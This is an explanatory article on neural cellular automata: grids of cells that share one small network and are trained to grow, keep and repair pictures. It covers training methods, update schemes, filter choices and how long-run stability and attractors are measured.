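# Neural cellular automata as test systems for self-repairing collectives

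## What neural cellular automata are and why collectives are studied with them

A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network. At each step, the network takes in the numbers stored in a cell and its immediate neighbours and computes a change to that cell's numbers. No cell has access to the whole grid, and no outside controller directs the cells. After training, the cells can together grow a picture from a single starting cell, rebuild erased parts of it, converge on one label for the shape they form, or control a simulated robot. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model. Researchers in machine learning, artificial life and developmental biology have since used it as a small test system for collectives, which are groups whose behaviour arises from many members acting on local information.

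### A cellular automaton by example

The NCA is a variant of the cellular automaton, a much older construction. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) defines a cellular automaton as a space of cells, a neighbourhood relation that lists each cell's neighbours, a finite list of states that a cell can be in, and a rule. The rule determines a cell's next state from the present states of the cell and its neighbours. Usually every cell follows the same rule.

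The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life. The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway invented it, and *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) made it famous. It runs on an unbounded checkerboard where each cell is either live or empty and has eight neighbours, four along the sides and four at the corners. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and dies otherwise. An empty cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours. All cells update at once, so a newly live cell doesn't affect its neighbours until the next step.

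Three live cells in a horizontal row become a column after one step and a row again after the next. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. Conway called this pattern a blinker. Four live cells in a two-by-two square, called a block, do not change, because each has three live neighbours and no empty cell around them touches more than two.

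The block also provides a simple example of repair. If one of its four cells is removed, the remaining three each have two live neighbours and survive, and the empty corner has exactly three, so it fills in. The block is whole after one step, although the rule contains no description of a block. If an extra live cell is instead added against the side of the block, two of the original cells have four live neighbours and die, the disturbance spreads, and the board is empty by the fourth step. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. Because the block recovers from only some small disturbances, any claim that a pattern is an attractor must specify the disturbances for which it holds.

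Life has simple rules, but its patterns are hard to predict. Conway followed a five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 steps without finding out whether it would settle down. Computer enthusiasts later found that it does so only after 1,103 steps, as Gardner reports in the book version of the column, which begins with *The Game of Life, Part I*.

### The search for rules

Cellular automata go back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know what logical organisation would let a machine reproduce itself. He first imagined a machine floating on a lake of spare parts and collecting what it needed to build a copy. Burks judged that the complications of moving parts were not worth the trouble, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, von Neumann worked on the cellular version from the fall of 1952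 until late 1953 and never finished the design. Burks completed and edited the manuscript, which was published in 1966. In the design, each cell has 29 possible states and four neighbours, and the self-reproducing pattern covers about 200,000 cells.

Von Neumann and Conway both worked out their rules by hand, with Conway settling on the laws of Life after long experimentation. People then explored what those rules could produce. The inverse problem is to find a local rule that makes the whole grid show a given pattern or behaviour. There are far too many possible rules to try them all. A three-by-three patch of two-state cells can take 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 different arrangements, and a rule must assign "live" or "empty" to each, which makes 2<sup>512</sup> possible rules, or about 10<sup>154</sup>.

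The physicist Norman Packard first proposed searching this space with evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate rules, keep the better ones, and recombine and mutate them. In the 1990s, *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, applied the method to a task that requires the whole grid to act together. Their automaton is a ring of cells, 149 in the smallest version, each holding a 0 or a 1 and reading three neighbours on either side. All the cells should end at 1 if more than half start at 1, and at 0 if fewer than half do. This is trivial for a program that can count the ones in the whole ring, but no cell can do so because each reads only seven entries, including its own.

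The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state among those seven. Crutchfield and colleagues tested it on 10,000 random starting states for each of three ring sizes, and it never gave the right answer. Blocks of ones and blocks of zeros form quickly, and where two blocks meet, nothing in the rule decides between them. The better evolved rules could bring the whole ring to agreement by using signals that travel along it and carry information about the balance of ones and zeros in distant regions. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) reports that only nine of 300 evolutionary runs produced a high-performing rule. Mathematicians have also proved that no single two-state rule with a fixed reach can solve the task perfectly on rings of every size, so even an unlimited search would not find one.

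Growing a pattern is the same sort of inverse problem. Julian Miller evolved automata whose cells formed a French flag and repaired it. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025) name this work as a forerunner in their review of the field, *Neural cellular automata*.

### How training finds a rule

Evolutionary search uses only each candidate's score. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which computes how a slight change in each parameter, or adjustable number, would affect the error, and therefore which way to move all the parameters at once. Backpropagation needs smooth functions, and a rule table isn't smooth because each entry is either "live" or "empty", with nothing in between.

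*Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2018) showed that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton exactly. Convolutional networks, the standard tool for images, apply the same small filter at every position. A first layer with three-by-three filters gathers the information needed from each cell's neighbourhood (for Life, the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours). Later layers then process each cell separately, replacing the rule table. Gilpin also trained large networks, with twelve hidden layers of 100 units each, on before-and-after images from automata with randomly chosen rules. These networks learned every rule in the study, but narrower ones often got stuck during training.

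Those networks could copy from a record of the rule in action, but the inverse problem provides only a target. Mordvintsev and colleagues solved this by replacing on-or-off cells with cells whose state is a list of continuous numbers. Some of the numbers are visible output, such as the colour of a pixel. The rest, called hidden channels, have no assigned meaning and can become memory or signals between neighbours during training. "If you don't do that, it just doesn't work," Mordvintsev says of the hidden channels in Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*. In the growing models, one number records opacity, and a cell counts as living, and so takes part in the pattern, if it or a cell next to it has an opacity above 0.1.

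The rule that turns these numbers into new ones, the update rule, is a neural network shared by all cells. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network*, write one step of it as

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = s<sub>i</sub>(t) + f<sub>φ</sub>(N<sub>i</sub>(t))

where s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the state of cell i at step t, N<sub>i</sub>(t) stands for the states in its neighbourhood, the cell itself included, and f<sub>φ</sub> is the network with its parameters φ. The network puts out a change, which the cell adds to what it already holds. Because φ carries no index i, there is one set of parameters for the entire grid.

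Training uses rollouts, which are runs of the automaton for a number of steps, in the simplest case from a single living cell. After each rollout, the program compares the visible channels with the target picture and computes an error. It then traces how that error depends on φ back through every step of the run (backpropagation through time), adjusts φ a little, and starts again. The 2020 network had about 8,000 parameters. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon found that a network needs just 25 to run Life's rule, Quanta Magazine reports. But a network large enough to carry out a rule is often too small to learn it. *Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021) summarises an experiment in which networks learned to predict one or two steps of an automaton only when they were two to ten times larger than the task required, and failed entirely at three steps or more.

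Most NCAs also drop Life's simultaneous updates. In an asynchronous update, each cell at each step either applies its change or skips it at random. This can destroy the blinker. If the two end cells of the row die before the cells above and below have come alive, a single live cell remains, and it dies too. The block survives any order of updates because none of its cells has a change to make. Mordvintsev used random updates partly because patterns grown in lockstep looked unnatural. Hartl and colleagues give them a larger role, because a rule trained under random skipping cannot depend on exact timing, and this favours patterns that are attractors.

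### What strict locality adds

Neural cellular automata use familiar machine learning methods, and an engineer can build one with standard software. Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, call their version a "recurrent convolutional model". It is convolutional because the same filters apply at every place on the grid, and recurrent because the output of one step is the input of the next.

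NCAs differ from ordinary image networks in how far information can travel. Image classifiers usually shrink the picture from layer to layer, so the last layers combine evidence from the whole picture. An NCA normally keeps the grid at full size, and each cell reads only its neighbourhood. If that neighbourhood is three by three, information can move at most one cell per step, including diagonally, a limit Conway called the speed of light in the Game of Life. Spitznagel and Keuper calculate that a signal from the centre of a grid 256 cells wide needs at least 128 steps to reach the edge. A wound therefore cannot affect a distant cell until a signal has had time to reach it.

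Because all the cells share one rule, two cells can behave differently only if their states or surroundings differ, or if chance made one of them skip a step. The group therefore has no specialists whose loss would remove an ability. Erasing half a picture destroys the states of the cells in that half, including anything stored in their hidden channels, but every remaining cell still has the rule for rebuilding the picture.

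### The biological question

The people who built the first NCAs were interested in how bodies grow and regenerate. Levin, one of the four, is a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and the 2020 article describes the field's biggest puzzle as how a collective of cells "knows what to build and when to stop". A salamander regrows a lost limb and then stops. An early mammalian embryo cut in two becomes two complete animals. Randazzo and colleagues cite experiments in which surgeons grafted a salamander's tail onto its flank and it slowly remodeled into a limb, the organ that belongs there. Biologists know many of the genes that regeneration requires, but Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that the procedure sufficient for cells to reach a particular anatomy is still unknown. An NCA is an example in which local updates alone are sufficient, though it doesn't show whether animals use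 anything similar. Ken Stanley, a researcher who has studied both natural and computational evolution, warned in Quanta Magazine that an NCA is shown its target during training, whereas evolution was never given an ideal form of a fish to aim for.

### Four questions about trained collectives

The interest extends beyond anatomy to brains, immune systems and insect colonies, which all consist of many similar parts with limited communication and no central control. Crutchfield and colleagues observed that such systems are hard to control and to program. The editors of *Thread* (2020), the article series in which the first NCA papers appeared, set out to "learn agent-level policies that satisfy system-level objectives". An NCA is convenient for this purpose because an experimenter can record every number in every cell, erase any region, swap the rule in chosen cells and run the same trial a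 thousand times. Hartl and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models with largely uniform cells, and that the rules found by training are hard to interpret even when every parameter is open to inspection.

The experiments address four questions. The first is whether a trained collective can repair kinds of damage that were not part of its training. Regeneration here means that a damaged pattern returns to its target through local updates alone. A film of a lizard pattern regrowing its tail does not show whether the same rule would repair a different wound equally well. The second question is how long a grown pattern lasts. Training usually checks the pattern after some dozens of steps, but a useful system has to maintain it for thousands.

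The third is what happens when some of the cells are corrupted. Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist who works on NCAs, told Scientific American that with local self-organisation "you don't have one failure point". That describes a collective that loses cells. An adversarial cell instead stays in place and keeps sending signals, but it runs a different rule, trained to change what the whole collective does. The host cells around it keep their original rule, and the experiments measure how many adversarial cells it takes to change the host cells' behaviour.

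The last question is whether this research is relevant to groups of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that divide up work and exchange messages. Like the cells, the agents produce a joint result although each has only part of the information. But they are far more complex than a cell with 8,000 parameters, and they are not confined to a grid.

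## Building cells that grow a pattern from a single seed

The design that Mordvintsev and colleagues published in 2020 is still a common starting point for neural cellular automata. In their first experiment, one living cell had to grow into a small picture, such as a lizard emoji. Each cell stores sixteen numbers. Three fixed filters summarise its neighbourhood, a two-layer network turns the summary into a change of state, and two masks determine whether the change takes effect. Sato, Masumori and Ikegami trained 48 models with the same architecture in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026).

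### What a cell stores and perceives

The first three of the sixteen channels hold red, green and blue, the fourth holds opacity, and the remaining twelve are hidden. An empty cell contains sixteen zeros. The seed has zeros in its three colour channels, which makes it black, and ones in the other thirteen.

A three-by-three neighbourhood contains 9 × 16 = 144 numbers. The filters reduce these to 48 by computing three values for each channel. The identity filter passes on the cell's own value. The two Sobel filters, which come from edge detection in image processing, estimate how steeply the channel changes from left to right and from top to bottom. The horizontal filter K<sub>x</sub> multiplies the nine values in the neighbourhood by these weights and adds up the results:

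| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The vertical filter K<sub>y</sub> has the same weights with rows and columns exchanged. Both filters give zero where a channel is uniform, so they respond only to differences between neighbours.

### From perception to a new state

One update of cell i consists of four operations:

p<sub>i</sub> = [s<sub>i</sub>, (K<sub>x</sub> ∗ s)<sub>i</sub>, (K<sub>y</sub> ∗ s)<sub>i</sub>]

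Δ<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>2</sub> max(0, W<sub>1</sub>p<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>

y<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> + m<sub>i</sub>Δ<sub>i</sub>

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = g<sub>i</sub>(s) g<sub>i</sub>(y) y<sub>i</sub>

Here s is the state of the grid at step t, and p<sub>i</sub> is the list of 48 perceived numbers. The second line is the network. Each of the 128 units in its first layer takes a weighted sum of the 48 numbers, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Without that last operation, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The second layer combines the 128 results into sixteen changes, one per channel.

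The rule's first layer has 48 × 128 weights and 128 constants, or 6,272 parameters. The second has 128 × 16 weights and 16 constants, or 2,064. The total is 8,336, since the fixed filters add no parameters. A picture 40 pixels square contains 6,400 colour and opacity values, so a rule that grows a single emoji of that size has more parameters than the picture has values and doesn't compress it.

Training starts with all the weights and constants of the second layer at zero. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) explains that the untrained rule therefore leaves every cell unchanged. A random starting rule would be risky because errors compound over a rollout. A value that grew by 10% per step would be about 450 times larger after 64 steps. The rule can still learn when it starts from zeros. The first adjustment can change only the second layer, but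 once that layer's weights differ from zero, later adjustments can change the first layer too.

The factor m<sub>i</sub> makes the update asynchronous. It is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and it applies to all sixteen channels of a cell together.

The last line applies the living-cell mask. The function g<sub>i</sub> is 1 if cell i counts as living under the 0.1 opacity threshold, and 0 otherwise. The program checks this before and after the change and sets a cell to zero if either check fails. The mask makes the pattern grow outward from the seed, since a cell far from any living cell cannot change. It also prevents growth from restarting once no cell has an opacity above 0.1.

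Information can normally travel only one cell per step, but the mask slightly loosens this limit. The second check reads the neighbours' proposed states, which depend on the neighbours' own surroundings. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (Zuo, Shi and Liu, 2026) therefore puts the reach of one full update at up to two cells.

### One cell through one update

A version with only two channels, opacity and one hidden channel, is small enough to work out by hand. The seed starts at 1 in both channels, and every other cell starts at 0. Suppose the network has two units that both use only the horizontal difference in opacity, which the table calls d.

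| | Cell to the right of the seed | Cell to the left of the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal difference d | −2 | 2 |
| First unit, max(0, −0.4d − 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second unit, max(0, 0.4d − 0.2) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Change in opacity, half the sum of the units | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Change in the hidden channel, second unit minus first | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The cell on the right has the seed as its left-hand neighbour, where K<sub>x</sub> has the weight −2. The network's output would raise the cell's opacity from 0 to 0.3 and lower its hidden channel from 0 to −0.6. If the random draw gives m = 0, the cell stays empty for this step. If it gives m = 1, the change is applied and the cell passes both checks of the mask. It passes the first because the seed next to it has an opacity of 1, and the second because the seed is still there and the cell's own opacity is now 0.3.

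The cell diagonally above and to the right of the seed has d = −1, so its opacity rises to 0.1, which is not above the threshold, but the cell survives because it touches the seed. The cell two places to the right of the seed perceives only zeros and stays empty.

The cells on either side of the seed started out identical and ran the same rule, yet their hidden channels now hold opposite values. At later steps the rule can use this difference to grow a head on one side and a tail on the other. The difference comes entirely from the Sobel filter, which gives every cell the same built-in left and right.

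### Training from a single seed

In the first experiment, every rollout began with the seed and lasted a random number of steps T between 64 and 96. The program then computed the squared error on the visible channels,

L = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖v<sub>i</sub>(T) − v<sub>i</sub>*‖²

where N is the number of cells, v<sub>i</sub>(T) is the colour and opacity of cell i at the end, and v<sub>i</sub>* is its target. The hidden channels do not appear in L. The rollout must be long enough for growth to reach the edge of the picture, about 20 cells from the seed in a 40-pixel target. In 64 steps each cell gets about 32 chances to change.

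The same parameters φ act at every step, so backpropagation through time adds up their effects on the error:

dL/dφ = Σ<sub>t</sub> (∂L/∂s(T)) (∂s(T)/∂s(t+1)) (∂s(t+1)/∂φ)

The sum runs over all steps t from 0 to T − 1. The last factor is the immediate effect of φ on the state after step t. The middle factor carries that effect through the rest of the rollout, and the first converts it into a change in the error. At the start of training, only the seed and the eight cells around it can contribute, because the mask keeps all other cells at zero.

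To compute this sum, the program normally keeps the intermediate states of the whole rollout in memory, so training even a tiny network takes a lot of memory. Spitznagel and Keuper measured memory use and training time on pictures 64 pixels square with rollouts of 32 steps. An NCA with 19,376 parameters needed 2.8 gigabytes and 29 milliseconds per training step. A U-Net, a standard image network that produces its output in one pass, needed only 0.2 gigabytes and 3.6 milliseconds, despite having 2.8 million parameters. For a 256-pixel picture, the NCA's training memory reached 14.3 gigabytes, and a 512-pixel picture did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The NCA can instead grow a compressed version of the picture, which a separately trained decoder turns into pixels. This cut the memory for the 256-pixel case to about half a gigabyte, but the cells then no longer correspond to pixels,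 so a builder can't study damage or signals in the picture itself.

Zuo and colleagues trained ten models to grow a pattern from a single seed, five on a flower and five on a heart. They counted a model as successful if its mean squared error at step 96 was below 0.02. All ten succeeded, and the median error for the flower was 0.000066.

But L does not depend on what happens after the rollout ends. Because the rollout length is random, the picture must look right across a window of 32 steps, but a rule that ruins it at step 200 has the same loss as one that preserves it. Mordvintsev and colleagues saw some of their patterns explode and others decay, while a few stayed almost stable or regrew erased parts. In the 2026 experiment, eight of the ten models had drifted off target by step 4,096, with an error above 0.15. The original remedy was to start training rollouts from a store of earlier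 results, called the sample pool.

### Whether the updates have to be random

Zuo and colleagues also tested the 0.5 update probability, this time in models trained with a sample pool. They trained ten models with random updates and ten with synchronous updates, in which every cell changed at every step, and kept all other settings equal. All ten models with random updates passed the test at step 96, but only three of the synchronous models did. Six of the seven that failed ended as empty grids. The training error had fallen below 0.001 at some point in all nine synchronous runs with surviving records, so the final rule needs to be tested even if the error was low during training.

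The advantage of random updates depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. All four runs that retrained failed synchronous set-ups at lower rates passed. Models trained with random updates can also run without them, and all ten held their picture for 4,096 steps when every cell updated at once. A builder can therefore train with random updates, which make success more likely, and decide afterwards whether to keep them. Many builders keep them, and *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) does too. This is also the safer choice for claims about collectives without a common clock.

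Random updates can also suppress oscillation, which *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) gives as a reason for using them. If a disturbance would flip between +1 and −1 when all cells update together, its average after one step is zero when each cell instead flips with probability 0.5. But the cells now have different values, and these differences can grow. Zuo and colleagues derived the exact stability condition for a simple linear automaton and compared it with simulations of diffusion on a 32×32 grid. In four settings, a calculation based on the average alone predicted that disturbances would die out, but in the simulations they did not. The analysis covers only fixed linear rules, so it does not explain why the synchronous networks failed to train.

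### Fixed or learned filters

The Sobel filters are a design choice, and the filter weights can be learned in training instead. Spitznagel and Keuper built NCAtorch, an open-source library, to compare such choices. It splits an NCA into cell state, perception, update network and training procedure, and users can change one part in a configuration file while keeping the others the same. For each type of perception, they had a single rule grow five different emojis, and erased a circular region after step 149. They measured distance from the target with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a pretrained image network extracts. Lower values mean a closer match.

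| Perception | Parameters | Distance just before damage | Distance 300 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Sobel filters | 8,000 | 0.124 | 0.144 |
| Learned 3×3 filters | 23,000 | 0.060 | 0.128 |
| Learned 5×5 filters | 51,000 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Learned 3×3 and spread-out 5×5 filters | 71,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 3×3 attention | 80,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The model with learned 3×3 filters produced better pictures than the Sobel version at every stage, including after recovery, when it was slightly closer to the target. The Sobel version had the higher recovery score in the same study, 85% against 59%, because the score measures the share of lost quality that a model regains, and the Sobel version had less quality to lose.

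The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the filters, because the better models also had more parameters and two of them had wider neighbourhoods. The spread-out 5×5 filter has weights on every second cell, so it covers cells up to four places away. Spitznagel and Keuper conclude that regeneration improves when cells can take in information from beyond their immediate surroundings. This is a reason to use wide filters when the goal is good pictures, but they are unsuitable for studying what strictly local cells can do. Attention, in which each cell weighs its neighbours according to their contents, gave good pictures with a 3×3 neighbourhood, but training was unstable, and each step took about seven times as long as with ordinary learned filters in the separate compute benchmark.

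Adding another fixed filter, the Laplacian, is an improvement that requires less computation. The Laplacian measures the difference between a cell and the weighted average of its neighbours. *Texture Generation with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) uses it alongside the original three filters, and Randazzo, Mordvintsev and Fouts (2023), in *Growing Steerable Neural Cellular Automata*, report that it greatly improves training speed and results. In the 2020 network, it would add sixteen numbers to what each cell perceives and 2,048 parameters to the network.

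Producing a picture does not require an NCA. In the emoji comparison, a U-Net with 25,000 parameters matched the targets about as closely as the NCA with learned 3×3 filters, and an image generator of the same size, trained against a critic network, matched them more closely.

### Which way is up

Fixed filters have another advantage, which is that an experimenter can turn them. In the rotation experiment of 2020, Mordvintsev and colleagues took a trained rule and rotated what every cell perceived by the same angle θ. If g<sub>x</sub> and g<sub>y</sub> are the outputs of the two Sobel filters, the network receives

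p<sub>x</sub> = g<sub>x</sub> cos θ + g<sub>y</sub> sin θ

p<sub>y</sub> = g<sub>y</sub> cos θ − g<sub>x</sub> sin θ

in their place. The seed then grows into a tilted version of the picture without any retraining. Since the filters are the rule's only source of direction, turning all of them together turns the whole pattern. On a square grid this is exact for quarter turns and approximate for other angles.

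Turning the pattern while the filters stay fixed has a very different result. In Google Research's *Isotropic Neural Cellular Automata*, a fully grown, stable lizard lost its shape after a 90-degree turn, even though such a turn introduces no copying error on a square grid. Patterns in the Game of Life keep working after the same turn because Conway's rule only counts neighbours and ignores where they are. The lizard's cells depend on a shared orientation that the designer built into each one. This is a form of outside coordination, so it weakens the claim that the cells organise themselves. It also makes training much easier, because a single symmetrical seed and a pixel-by-pixel comparison are enough.

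Cells in steerable NCAs share no common orientation, but each can still tell left from right. In one version, every cell stores its own angle in a channel that the rule can change but the cell can't perceive. In another, a cell takes its direction from the slope of one channel across its neighbourhood, much as living cells align with chemical gradients. Cells in isotropic NCAs have no direction at all. In the basic version, each cell perceives only its own state and the Laplacian, which has the same value on every side of the seed.

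Training is a problem when the cells around the seed perceive the same things, because something else has to make them differ before they can grow a lizard with a head and a tail. One solution is to start with several seeds. Steerable NCAs need two seeds with different colours, which fix the direction of growth. Isotropic NCAs need three seeds that do not lie on a line, because they also have to distinguish the picture from its mirror image. Rotating the group of seeds rotates the lizard. If the seeds are too close together, they give no clear axis, and if they are too far apart, each begins to build before the growths meet.

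The other solution keeps a single seed and changes how the program measures error. The program compares the result with the target in every rotation, and for isotropic NCAs in every reflection too, and uses the smallest error. The cells settle on a direction during growth, starting from the small differences that random updates create. Google Research found that some trained models could do this even when all cells updated at once, by amplifying rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. As a side effect of the new measure, many finished patterns slowly rotate, because the error is the same in every orientation.

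Randazzo, Mordvintsev and Fouts found that, under the same training settings, the steerable model took 10,000 training steps to produce a stable lizard, while the isotropic one took 30,000. But the isotropic rule is easy to move to other grids. Google Research ran rules from a square grid on hexagons, and even on irregular cells, where the lizard's tail sometimes came out mirrored relative to its body. The original filters are the simplest choice for growing a single upright picture, but the isotropic version is a better test of whether cells can reach agreement without a shared direction.

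### One picture per rule or many

The 2020 method trains a new rule for each target. A rule that can grow several pictures needs information about which one to grow. The conditional NCA of Spitznagel and Keuper gives every cell five extra inputs, one per emoji, with a 1 for the wanted emoji and 0 for the others. An experimenter can change these inputs during a run to turn the finished picture into another. But all cells receive this signal at once, so they don't have to pass information about the target to each other.

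Storing the design only in the seed keeps communication local. In *StampCA Conditional Neural Cellular Automata*, the starting cell contains a list of numbers that encodes the design, and the cells pass on the necessary information as they grow. Different seeds can grow into different pictures on the same grid. Spitznagel and Keuper similarly grew handwritten digits, using the seed's colour to determine which digit appeared. A separately trained classifier recognised every result. However, with squared error as the training loss, each seed colour produced almost the same image of its digit on every run.

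*Neural Cellular Automata Manifold* (Hernandez, 2021) combines NCAs with dynamic networks, whose weights depend on their input. One larger network generates a different update rule for each picture. This is useful for producing many images, but it means that part of the computation happens outside the cells.

The variational NCA in *Variational Neural Cellular Automata* (Palm, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022) can also produce images that were not in its training data. A conventional network, the encoder, converts a training image into a probability distribution over lists of numbers. The program draws a list from this distribution and uses it to fill a two-by-two block of cells. According to *Tech Imitates Life, Life Imitates Art*, the cells update their states and then each one divides into a two-by-two block of copies, pushing the others outward. Four such divisions produce a grid 32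 cells wide. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the distributions close to a standard one, so a random draw from the standard distribution can grow into a new image after training. Its images fell well short of those from the best generators of the time, but a single local rule produced a large variety of them. Palm and colleagues could also train the rule to form stable patterns that recovered from significant damage.

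## Keeping a grown pattern stable over long runs

Training only from the seed never tests the pattern after step 96, but experimenters may want to run the automaton for thousands of steps. In their second experiment of 2020, Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore changed the starting states used in training so that the rule would also learn to preserve a finished pattern.

### How small errors grow

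No trained rule reproduces its target exactly. Suppose one number in a finished pattern is off by 0.001, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, and every update multiplies this error by the same factor.

| Step | Deviation with factor 1.01 | Deviation with factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 96 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.000007 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.00000004 |

At step 96, the last step evaluated in training, both deviations are too small to see. After 1,000 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step has enlarged the error about 21,000 times, while a factor of 0.99 has nearly eliminated it, so the target is an attractor only with the factor of 0.99.

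A real rule does not multiply every deviation by the same factor. A grid 72 cells wide holds 82,944 numbers, and a deviation may grow in some of them and shrink in others. Large deviations also stop changing by a constant factor, partly because of the living-cell mask. If cells at the edge of a pattern become too opaque, they bring empty neighbours to life and the pattern spreads, which Mordvintsev and colleagues called exploding. If cells lose opacity, they die and leave their neighbours without support, so the pattern decays. Errors in colour or in the hidden channels can slowly turn a living pattern into something else.

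Zuo and colleagues measured whether small errors grow or shrink in trained models. At step 96, they added random noise of about 0.001 to every number in the living cells, then ran the disturbed and undisturbed copies for 64 steps with the same random updates. In models trained only from the seed, the difference between the copies typically grew threefold for a flower and more than fourfold for a heart. In models trained with a sample pool, it typically shrank to about a fifth of its initial size for the flower and an eighth for the heart.

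Slow drift also appears in practical applications. In *Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata for Remote Sensing Land Cover Segmentation* (2026), an automaton sharpens the boundaries between land types in overhead images. It was trained without a pool on runs of up to 64 steps. Its improvement over the starting map peaked at 2.36 percentage points around steps 60 to 72, then fell to 1.96 points at step 96 and 0.60 at step 128. Cells that have agreed on a digit's label can lose their agreement in a similar way.

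### The sample pool

With the settings that Zuo and colleagues used, training with a sample pool works as follows:

1. Fill the pool with 1,024 copies of the seed.
2. Draw eight states at random.
3. Replace the one with the highest error with a fresh seed.
4. Run the rule on all eight for a random number of steps between 64 and 96.
5. Compute the error against the target, trace it back through those steps and adjust the parameters.
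6. Put the eight new states into the pool in place of the ones drawn, and return to step 2.

At first the training pool contains only seeds and half-grown patterns. Later it fills with finished pictures that have various small errors, and the rule is still trained to turn them into the same target. A rule that multiplies a deviation by 1.01 at each step would more than double it over an 80-step rollout, raising the error, while a factor of 0.99 would more than halve it. Training therefore favours rules that shrink deviations, which makes the target an attractor. Including a fresh seed in every batch keeps the rule able to grow the picture from scratch, and replacing the worst state removes ruined patterns.

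The pool also lets training reach much later states without using more memory, since backpropagation still covers at most 96 steps. If the procedure replaced one of the eight states at random, a pattern would last eight rollouts on average, or about 640 steps. Good patterns should last longer because the procedure removes the worst. Over the study's 8,000 iterations, training draws each place in the pool about 62 times, so a few patterns could last several thousand steps.

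The details of the pool vary between versions. Spitznagel and Keuper, for example, start with an empty pool, use a stored state with a set probability, and discard the oldest states first.

Zuo and colleagues trained ten models with each of three methods and ran all thirty for 4,096 steps. They counted a pattern as retained if it was alive, contained no extreme values and had an error of at most 0.15. This limit is lenient because an empty grid has an error of only 0.06 against the flower. The last column of the table applies the stricter limit they used for a freshly grown picture to their results at the end of the run.

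| Training | Retained at step 4,096 | Error below 0.02 at step 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| From the seed only | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With a sample pool | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a sample pool and damage | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

All thirty had met the stricter limit at step 96. During the long run, the seed-only models stayed alive and produced no runaway numbers, but they ended up with the wrong picture. Their median error rose from below 0.0001 to 0.26 for the flower and 0.34 for the heart. The pool clearly made the difference here, although the study covers only two pictures and one architecture. Mordvintsev and colleagues also found that pool-trained models often regrew erased parts, even though their training had included no damage.

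*Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that varying the probability that a cell updates during training improved long-term stability, without any training for persistence. In *TextNCA* (2026), an automaton that predicts text was still changing substantially at its twelfth and last trained step, and further steps made its predictions worse. Training with a varying number of steps allowed the step count to be adjusted within the trained range, but the best perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 60 to 101.

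### What a stable pattern does

A pattern may look stable while the automaton's full state is still changing. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) trained three models to grow the 2020 gecko, using a sample pool and damage. They updated every cell at every step because random updates make the mathematics harder. In one model, the gecko looked finished by step 60, but the full state took about 1,000 steps to settle. They allowed 2,000 to 4,000 steps before treating a model as having reached its attractor.

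None of the three models settled into a fixed state. One repeated a cycle, and the other two probably combined several rhythms without ever repeating exactly. The movements were tiny. For example, the repeating model stayed within a region of about 0.016 by 0.017 in its two main directions of change.

Kvalsund and Stovold also estimated Lyapunov exponents, the average rates per step at which small deviations grow (positive) or shrink (negative). The largest exponents in the three models were 0, −0.005 and −0.009. The last means that deviations shrink by a factor of about 0.99 per step, close to the example above. The zero fits a repeating cycle, because a small shift forward along a cycle neither grows nor shrinks. To check whether the motion in the other two models was slowly dying out, the researchers ran them for 60,000 steps. The size of the motion fluctuated slightly but showed no downward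 trend. An attractor is defined by behavior over an unlimited future, so these runs support the claim but cannot prove it.

After large damage, every gecko regained its correct appearance, but some ended up in a different cycle. In the repeating model, the centre of the new cycle was 0.6 from the original, compared with 0.0009 for a run that returned to the original cycle. This is possible because training checks only the visible channels, so many hidden states can produce the same picture.

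A damaged pattern can also settle into the wrong image. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) studied a gecko pattern that switches between green and blue when it receives a signal. When they erased its middle while it was blue, it healed but turned green without a signal and stayed green until the end of the run. A test that checked only whether the pattern had settled would have counted this as a success.

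### Two organisms side by side

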